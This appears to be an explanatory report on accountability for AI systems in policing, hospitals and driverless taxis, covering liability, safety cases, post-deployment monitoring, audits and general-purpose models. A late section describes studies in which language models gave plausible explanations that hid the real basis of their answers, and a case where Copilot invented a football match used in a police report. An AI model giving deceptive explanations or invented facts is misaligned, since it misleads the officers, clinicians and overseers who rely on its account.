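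William Webster, who currently oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, welcomed the plan but listed seven unanswered questions in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He has watched deployments and seen forces work differently. His questions include how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, whether the watchdog will have enough money, and what will go into the statute and what into the code. The split between statute and code affects who can relax the rules later, since ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act.

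The bill will not apply in Scotland, where the police also want to use the cameras. In *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* (O'Sullivan, 2026), Webster says that without a statute, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate. The Scottish government replies that this is an operational matter, and that data protection law, human rights law and a statutory code already bind the force.

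The government's plan meets only some of the demands that civil liberties groups made before it was announced. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls for a statutory list of permitted purposes, independent authorisation and a properly funded watchdog. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026) also calls for an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance. The government's announcement promises a watchdog but does not mention independent approval of deployments, which Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires. Prior approval matters because a regulator can refuse a deployment before it causes harm, while an injunction comes afterwards.

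Other groups object to the cameras themselves. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asks for a ban in most cases. *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026) reports that in August 2026 eight organisations asked the force to halt its planned roll-out. For these groups, a better framework could be a setback because it would make the cameras permanent and respectable. Supporters can point to the 173 arrests that the Home Office attributes to fixed cameras in Croydon over six months. Accountability rules cannot settle this dispute, but they affect who decides it, and a bill at least puts the question to Parliament.

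Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for "a named, accountable human" behind every AI-assisted decision. If forces name the constable who received the alert, they will create another crumple zone, with the constable taking the blame for more senior officers' decisions. Forces should instead name the senior officer who approved the watchlist, threshold and location. The constable should answer only for how they checked the alert and treated the person.

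### Liability passed down the chain

In Bridges, a police force had to answer for software that its maker would not let the force inspect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the UK Parliament, sees this as a general problem. In September, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have less money and information than the developers, and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

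Accountability is usually assigned by contract. Suppose a hospital pays £60,000 a year for software, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. A patient wins £900,000 from the hospital for an error caused entirely by the software. The hospital can recover only £60,000 of this from the supplier, which therefore has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the error. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer cannot use such a clause against the injured patient, but the clause may still hold between the hospital and the supplier.

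The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm. It proposes an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would have a duty of due diligence that varies with their role and the seriousness of the risk (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

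Liability should vary by role, because moving all of it to developers would also be a mistake. A developer cannot see that a hospital has doubled its radiologists' workload, or that a police force has put the cameras outside a mosque. A deployer with no liability would have less reason to care about either. The government had two months to respond to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that it made no commitments by that deadline.

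### Mapping responsibility for three harms

Before a system goes into use, an organisation can find gaps in accountability by choosing one likely harm and writing down who would answer for each part of it. The table shows this for a cancer missed in an EU hospital, a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in Britain once the 2024 Act is fully in force, and a wrongful stop in England.

| Who answers | For what | To whom | Possible consequences |
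|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed cancer** | | | |
| Radiologist | How carefully they read the images | Hospital, professional regulator | Retraining, loss of licence |
| Hospital | Choice of software, threshold, workload | Patient, courts, health authority | Damages, loss of screening work |
| Manufacturer | Defects, updates, accuracy of its claims | Patient, courts, notified body | Damages, withdrawal of approval |
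| **Struck pedestrian** | | | |
| Authorised company | How the car drove | Vehicle regulators | Fine, suspension, forced changes |
| Licensed operator | Remote staff, maintenance | Licensing authority | Fine, loss of licence |
| Insurer | Compensation | Pedestrian, courts | Payment, then a claim against those at fault |
| **Wrongful stop** | | | |
| Officer | Checks after the alert, treatment of the person | Force, police complaints body | Misconduct proceedings |
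| Chief constable | Watchlist, threshold, location, tests for bias | Courts, elected officials, data regulator, future watchdog | Damages, injunction |
| Software supplier | What it promised about accuracy | Police force | Loss of the contract |

The supplier of facial recognition is the least likely to be held accountable. It answers only to the police force that buys its software, and the force may be satisfied if the software produces many arrests. Even in the EU, product liability would not help someone who was humiliated in front of their neighbours for half an hour, because the new directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Police forces will have to make up for this in their contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to disclose test results for each ethnic group and to pay a penalty if the software performs worse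 in use than in the tests.

In the missed cancer case, every party answers to someone, but the patient may not know which party failed. She would need the software's score, the threshold, the radiologist's notes and perhaps an expert to decide whom to sue. The pedestrian is better off, because the insurer pays first and disputes liability with the companies afterwards. A hospital could offer something similar by investigating every such complaint itself, compensating the patient where she has a good claim, and pursuing the manufacturer for its share. The person police wrongly stopped has to choose between complaining to the force, complaining to the data regulator and going to court, and may get a different partial answer from each. The new watchdog would be an obvious body to handle all such complaints, if Parliament gives it the power.

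## Checking that the requirements are met after deployment

People can hold a hospital, a taxi company or a police force to account only for failures they know about, and many failures go unnoticed. If a sepsis alarm fails to go off for a patient with sepsis, the nurse gets no sign that it has failed. If a driverless taxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the failure doesn't appear in crash statistics. An organisation should therefore write down before deployment why it expects the system to meet its requirements, and then keep checking whether those reasons still hold.

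### Safety cases

Engineers set out their reasons for believing a system is safe, with the evidence for each, in a safety case. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to write one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, requires one too.

The argument starts from a claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in the city centre in dry weather". Engineers break the claim into narrower ones and explain why these support it, until every claim rests on evidence. They might support "the taxi does not hit pedestrians" with "it detects them in time" and "it brakes hard enough", and support those with the results of track tests using dummies. A critic who doubts the conclusion can then point to the faulty claim or inference.

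A safety case does not guarantee honest work. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. People had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

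### Extending the argument to ethics

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, apply the same method to ethics. Their top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose in its intended context. A use is acceptable in their sense if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team that writes the case builds up to the top claim in four steps:

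1. **Benefits.** The team lists everyone who could benefit, from passengers to the city council. For each benefit it shows what kind it is, how likely it is, and how much it matters to that group.
2. **Harms.** It does the same for risks. These include injuries, but also the loss of privacy for pedestrians whom the cameras film, and the loss of work for human taxi drivers.
3. **Autonomy.** It shows that the service does not manipulate or deceive people, that they or a trusted regulator have consented, and that someone can stop a malfunctioning car. The car should also respond to reasons its passengers would endorse. A woman travelling alone at night may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.
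4. **Justice.** It compares the three resulting tables. No group may bear only risks, groups that gain very little must get compensation, and the service must not entrench existing inequalities. The team and representatives of those affected then adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

The justice argument directly supports the top claim and draws on the other three arguments. Transparency supports all four, because nobody can judge a claim without enough true, relevant and clear information.

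One branch of the argument links the top claim, that the service is acceptable, to evidence. The claim depends partly on benefits and risks being fairly shared, which requires residents to gain something, such as cleaner air, as shown by air quality readings. Porter and colleagues suggest that the council publish the readings and reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed threshold.

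### Where the argument can be attacked

The definition depends heavily on the word "reasonably". If residents object to being filmed, the company can reply that their objection is unreasonable, and the definition doesn't settle who is right. Porter and colleagues want vulnerable groups to be well represented in the discussion, and an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep it from serving the most powerful. That helps, but someone still has to choose and pay the ethicist.

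A critic can also look for people missing from the tables. The paper raises the question of whether the argument should include miners, workers who label training images, and future generations. If even one missing group bears only risks, the claim about justice fails.

The evidence is weakest for harms that are hard to measure. Porter and colleagues say the main practical limitation of their pattern is the lack of defined measures, and they leave open how to quantify psychological harm or constraints on autonomy. A company could use guesses for these values and still produce a diagram that looks convincing.

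The top claim may also not follow from the claims below it, even if they are all true. The pattern leaves responsibility to a separate argument, so a taxi service could satisfy the pattern without anyone being answerable for a crash. The paper includes no test of the pattern on a real system, and real cases would probably reveal further gaps.

### Local validation and the Epic sepsis model

Much of the evidence in any such argument comes from tests done elsewhere. Local validation means testing the system on the people and in the conditions where the organisation will use it. The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen without it. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

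In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent), and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

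Epic and the researchers had measured different things. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. Because the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, it could score well by flagging patients whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis, which is a failure of construct validity. Outsiders found the problem because they had access to patient records and chose their own definition of sepsis.

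Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It set the threshold in each system to find 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

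| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. The alarm threshold that found 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so if the alarm misses all of them, it finds about 42 per cent of cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

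In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### Drift and monitoring thresholds

A system that passes local validation can still get worse as patients, equipment or working habits change. Engineers call this drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alarm because covid had changed how likely a patient with a fever was to have bacterial sepsis.

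Drift can also be hard to see because people react to the software. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and researchers often use those orders to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the model look more accurate than it was. They were somewhat reassured that the sepsis rate did not change when version 2 was introduced.

Monitoring requires a threshold at which somebody has to act. The hospital in the earlier, invented example promised a review if its alarm missed more than 1 in 5 patients. Suppose the hospital checks 20 sepsis cases a month. The table shows how often two possible rules would trigger a review.

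| Review if the alarm misses | Alarm still finds 80% | Has fallen to 70% | Has fallen to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more of 20 | 37% of months | 76% | 95% |
| 8 or more of 20 | 3% of months | 23% | 58% |

Under the first rule, staff would investigate a stable alarm more than four times a year and would probably stop taking the reviews seriously. Under the second, they would take over four months on average to notice a fall to 70 per cent. The hospital could use both, with a doctor reading the patients' notes after five misses and the medical director deciding after eight whether to change the threshold or switch the alarm off. In either case, someone has to look for sepsis patients independently of the alarm, because its log contains only those for whom it sounded.

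### Who monitors, reports and withdraws

The law gives these tasks to different bodies in each domain.

| | Medical software in the EU | Driverless taxi in the US | Live facial recognition in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Hospital | Company, for each new city | Police force, or a laboratory it hires |
| Monitoring | Manufacturer and hospital | Company; regulators collect crash reports | Police force; the data protection regulator audits |
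| Incident reports | Manufacturer to the national authority, usually within 15 days | Company to the federal regulator, within five days for serious crashes | No general duty to report a mistaken stop to a regulator |
| Withdrawal | Hospital, manufacturer or national authority | Company, state or federal regulator | Police force, data protection regulator or court |

Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, a hospital that has reason to think a system presents a risk must also stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

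American crash reporting can work quickly. A Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, the same day, and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. Policing has no similar system, so a regulator may learn of a mistaken stop only if the person stopped complains.

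### Cruise and the missing half of the story

A duty to report an incident does not help if the report omits the most serious facts. On 3 October 2023, Cruise staff met regulators, a day after one of the company's taxis had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The staff planned to show the full video without describing what happened in it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

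California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon took its cars off the road nationwide and recalled the software in 950 of them. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, admitted submitting a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

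The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and found no evidence that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise did file reports, so an official who checked only that they had arrived would have found nothing wrong.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and remedy it. This is called a recall even if the remedy is a software update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a new software release that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The cars had long had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software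 in some cars determined that they were in the school bus's way and should move.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in Atlanta on 22 September, and its engineers identified the fault in October. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to search its bus-camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The district had found 19 incidents by the time it wrote to NHTSA. No car had hit anyone, so crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

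Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 school bus incidents in Austin happened after the company told the school district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but incidents continued into January.

One of them had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers commit the vast majority of such violations in Austin, according to School Bus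 Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That article's headline overstates the findings, because the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the month in which Waymo said it had finished the repair. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. Later changes may therefore have fixed the problem that the first repair did not.

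Something similar happened with construction zones. After several cars drove into closed freeway lanes in April and May 2026, a Waymo safety committee twice restricted freeway driving. The company updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November California barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls days later, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and concerned closed lanes and police hand signals. Waymo had been willing to withdraw its cars but had apparently brought them back too soon. A requirement to withdraw a system should therefore also specify what evidence allows its return, and preferably have someone outside the company check that evidence.

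### Auditing police facial recognition

In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on its audits of facial recognition in five police forces. It found some good practice but inconsistent compliance, and called for significant improvements. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, lists the main areas:

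- senior oversight, accountability and staff training
- records of what personal data a force uses, where it came from and who receives it
- the sources of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them
- checks on accuracy, and steps to reduce bias

Police forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. There were gaps in record keeping, and a force that doesn't know where an image came from may not notice that it should have deleted it.

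These audits examine paperwork and procedures more than performance. In its audit of South Wales and Gwent Police, the ICO (2025) said it looks at governance and the use of personal information and does not assess the technology in detail. In Essex, the ICO found "reasonable" assurance that the force's live facial recognition system complied with data protection law, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, but the force paused the system because of a separate study of its accuracy. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the audit recorded that Essex was monitoring the risk of bias, but a reader who saw only the audit's rating could easily have thought the software was fair.

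These audits largely leave out accuracy, which seems to be what the public cares about most. In research cited in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53 per cent of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use of the technology. Police forces need both an audit and an accuracy test, and should publish the results together.

### Compliance on paper

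Organisations can produce all the documents described in this section without making anyone safer. For example, they may keep a log that nobody reads, which is probably the case if nobody can name a decision that changed because of it. An auditor can ask who last opened the log, what they found and what they did next.

An override rate near zero is hard to interpret on its own, because reviewers should rarely overrule an accurate system. The auditor should compare the rate with the system's known error rate. If tests show that 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and reviewers overrule 0.1 per cent, they catch at most 1 in 20 errors.

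Organisations also tend to measure what is easy to count. A hospital can cut the number of sepsis alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this does not make the alerts more accurate. Waymo could report that every affected car had the new software while the school district was still counting Waymo cars that passed its buses. Police forces accepted, at least in part, all 107 of the ICO's recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer, but accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out. These figures are useful, but none of them measures whether patients, schoolchildren or passers-by are better off.

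### Do frameworks and audits change outcomes?

There is very little evidence that checking AI systems after deployment improves them, and most of it comes from outside medicine, transport and policing. The best evidence comes from public audits of commercial software that classifies people's sex from photographs. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' products made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper, those products' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 23 and 31 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity led the named companies to improve their products, though they might have done so anyway, and they knew which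 test to prepare for.

Mandatory audits have a less encouraging record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

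Medicine has better evidence about a simpler tool, the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams. In a trial in eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the teams adopted it. Ontario later required its hospitals to use the checklist, and they reported that they nearly always did. The death rate there went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario's death rate was already lower, which left fewer deaths to prevent, but the result is also consistent with staff ticking the boxes without changing how they worked.

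There seem to be no studies that compare harm to patients, road users or passers-by with and without ethics frameworks or impact assessments. Porter and colleagues propose some sensible tests of their own pattern, such as whether it uncovers problems that other methods miss and leads to concrete changes. They also suggest that people would welcome the systems and adopt them more widely in the longer term, but that would be weaker evidence that the systems do less harm.

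Regulators could learn more about whether their audits work, at little extra cost, by auditing in random order. The ICO, for example, could compare the police forces it has audited with those still waiting, using the same accuracy tests and the same count of mistaken stops. England and Wales have only 43 territorial forces, so the comparison would detect only large effects, but it would be better evidence than the number of recommendations accepted.

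## Using general-purpose models in professional work

A hospital can audit a sepsis alarm by counting the patients it misses, because the alarm has one known purpose. A general-purpose model is harder to audit because its task changes with each user's request. A doctor might ask it to draft a referral letter and later to check a drug dose, and the supplier may have tested neither use.

This makes each of the earlier steps harder. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital could become the legal provider of an emergency triage system by writing a prompt. A limit such as the sepsis alarm's "no more than 3 missed in 20" needs a definition of a miss, which is harder to write for a two-page summary that can invent facts, omit them or stress the wrong ones. Reviewers have to check fluent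 text instead of a score. Because a new use needs only a prompt, there is often no purchase or development project that would lead someone to assess it.

### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that guidance for the police still prescribes safeguards that suit only narrow AI. Developers of a narrow system have to define the task, label examples and measure errors, which also answers many questions about safety. A police force using a general-purpose model can skip all of these steps and still have a system that appears to work. Relins and Birks trace the consequences through four properties.

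Accuracy is harder to measure for general-purpose models than for face-matching software. Developers of face-matching software decide what counts as a correct answer before they train it, so they can calculate an error rate, and one police force's results are informative for another. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary of a witness statement, so any score for one has a problem of construct validity. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by omitting the one detail that helps the suspect. Even computer code, which is unusually easy to check, has this problem. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

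Testers can look for bias by comparing error rates between groups, as the National Physical Laboratory did with false alerts. A language model's bias may instead lie in its wording. It might describe one man as "aggressive" and another who behaved the same way as "distressed", a difference that error counts would miss. Models that pass direct tests for prejudice can still associate race with crime on indirect ones. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can read thousands of outputs closely enough to find such patterns. A police force could still test a sample by submitting the same statement twice with only the suspect's ethnicity changed, but it would have to repeat the test after every model update.

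General-purpose models can give a false impression of explainability. A police force that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect the model's calculations. It can ask for the model's reasons and will get a persuasive answer, but that answer may have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and their explanations were plausible but did not mention the pattern.

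Newer models seem to invent reasons for their answers less often. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. One small model gave contradictory answers, each with a confident justification, in 13 per cent of pairs, while the best model did so in 0.04 per cent. The test detects only contradictions, so it probably misses other invented reasons, and an officer who reads a single risk summary has no second answer to compare it with.

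The last property is accountability. A match score contributes only a limited part of a decision, so a police force can specify where the software's role ends and the officer's begins. An assessment written by a general-purpose model may contain the evidence, the argument and the recommendation, which leaves no clear line between the software's role and the officer's. Fluent text can also persuade people whether or not it is right. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

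### When checking means doing the work again

Most guidance relies on human review to deal with these problems. A person reviewing the output of a narrow tool adds something the software lacks, such as an officer's view of a passer-by's height. But when a general-purpose model writes an analysis, it has done the reviewer's own job, so the reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

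Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to write a report on a 30-minute incident, but only 10 minutes to edit an AI draft. The draft saves 30 minutes if the officer trusts it, but replaying the whole recording to check it takes just as long, so the officer would save no time.

The argument is overstated for invented facts, because a reviewer can often look up a name or date much faster than they could write a summary. It is convincing for omissions, because only someone who has read the source can notice what is missing.

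Many policies require strict review only for "high-stakes" uses, but it is hard to know in advance which uses these are. A supervisor may rely on a routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger. Errors in minor uses also accumulate. If 5,000 officers each used two summaries a day and 1 per cent of the summaries contained a serious error, the force would be using 100 seriously flawed summaries a day.

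Relins and Birks make four recommendations:

1. **Separate the two kinds of AI.** Guidance should specify which of its rules apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI. A product belongs to the second kind if any step in it uses a general-purpose model, however narrow the product looks.
2. **Prefer narrow tools.** Where a force could build or buy one that does the job, it should. Otherwise it should document why it could not.
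3. **Pause operational use in policing.** The pause would end when researchers have methods and findings that show how these models behave in particular police tasks.
4. **Set up an independent national body.** It would gather this evidence, publish its methods, decide which uses to permit, and suspend permission when a model changes.

The pause is the most debatable recommendation. Relins and Birks also argue that findings transfer poorly between settings, so each deployment must produce its own evidence under operational conditions, but a complete pause would prevent forces from collecting that evidence. Forces could learn a lot by running models on closed cases, but they would eventually need controlled trials, as medicine does. The comparison with narrow AI also leaves out unaided officers, whose reports contain errors too.

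### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that a deployer can give a general-purpose model a fixed task and test it comes from medicine. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the patient's record while the officer fills it in. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must read before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

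Penda did much of the work that Relins and Birks say deployers can skip. Its prompt included a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of each colour. Its staff graded 100 outputs of an earlier version and found none harmful. When gaps in patients' histories triggered too many red warnings, Penda relaxed that rule but kept the warning for missing vital signs.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a later trial that randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool.

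| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 39,849 in 15 clinics | 9,347 analysed, in 16 clinics |
| Reviewers' ratings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI |
| Patients' outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
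| Significant effect on outcomes? | No | No |

The first study found one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that officers without the tool made such an error in about a third of visits. With errors that common, better advice could matter a lot in that setting.

In the randomised trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. In one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool may prevent some failures, but the trial was too small to establish this.

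An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It rated 92 per cent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent, and the panel considered most of their decisions about the advice unjustified. Officers often disregarded good advice, so automation bias was apparently not the main problem here.

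The studies show that the accuracy of a general-purpose model can be measured in use. Penda fixed the task, so reviewers could count bad warnings, though this count leaves out problems that the tool wrongly marked green. The tool also avoids the difficulty of having people review a model's output, because the officer examines the patient and the model comments on the officer's work. Relins and Birks's argument applies mainly when the model writes and a person checks.

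Other findings support their argument. In both studies, reviewers judged the quality of care from notes, and the tool prompts clinical officers to write fuller notes, so part of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Agweyu and colleagues say it is an open question which outcome a trial should measure when a general-purpose technology supports a field as broad as primary care. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths. Penda also designed the tool so that its model can easily be replaced, but the trial's results apply to the version of GPT-4o released in May 2025.

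Tests of a model by itself are no substitute for trials with people using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study in which people used chatbots to work out what was wrong in described medical cases. The models alone identified relevant conditions in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group that did not use the models.

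### The match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. For another meeting eight days later, the force submitted a report mentioning a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, traces the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that someone in the force seems to have used without authorisation.

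The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the group had already made that decision on 16 October. But a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of those claims also came from an AI search. The group also intended to use the later report to reconsider the ban.

The chief constable twice gave MPs the wrong source for the match, first "social media scraping" and then a Google search. He corrected this in a letter in January 2026. According to the committee, he had not been told about Copilot before he gave evidence. The IOPC (2026), the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating him, three officers and a staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has made no findings yet.

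This is the kind of "low-stakes" use that worries Relins and Birks, since the result of a background search ended up in a document about public order. But checking it would not have meant redoing the work, as anyone could have looked up the fixture in a minute. People also made errors. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, including a claim that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam, which the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, blames confirmation bias and found that some material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit.

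A pause on operational use might not have stopped someone who was already using Copilot without permission. A rule requiring a named source for every factual claim in a briefing, and a second person to open and read that source, would have been more likely to work.

### Drafting police reports and clinical notes

Some American police departments use software that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of such departments in Michigan. The best-known product is Draft One, made by the camera company Axon. During a police call in Heber City, Utah, a Disney film was playing in the background, and the draft report described the officer turning into a frog.

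SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that absurd errors in AI-drafted police reports are the safest kind, because everyone notices them. If a draft said a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it, a tired officer could easily miss the error, which could help to justify a shooting.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people editing AI-written descriptions of videos, supports this concern. Only one of 13 editors corrected an instruction to turn a piece of paper by 45 degrees when the video showed 90, although most editors of another draft restored a conspicuous missing step. The comparison with police is imperfect, because these editors were novices and a police officer was present at the incident. But officers do not remember whole conversations, as Jorgensen and colleagues point out, so they would have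 to check a transcript against the recording. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried a tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, and has stopped using it.

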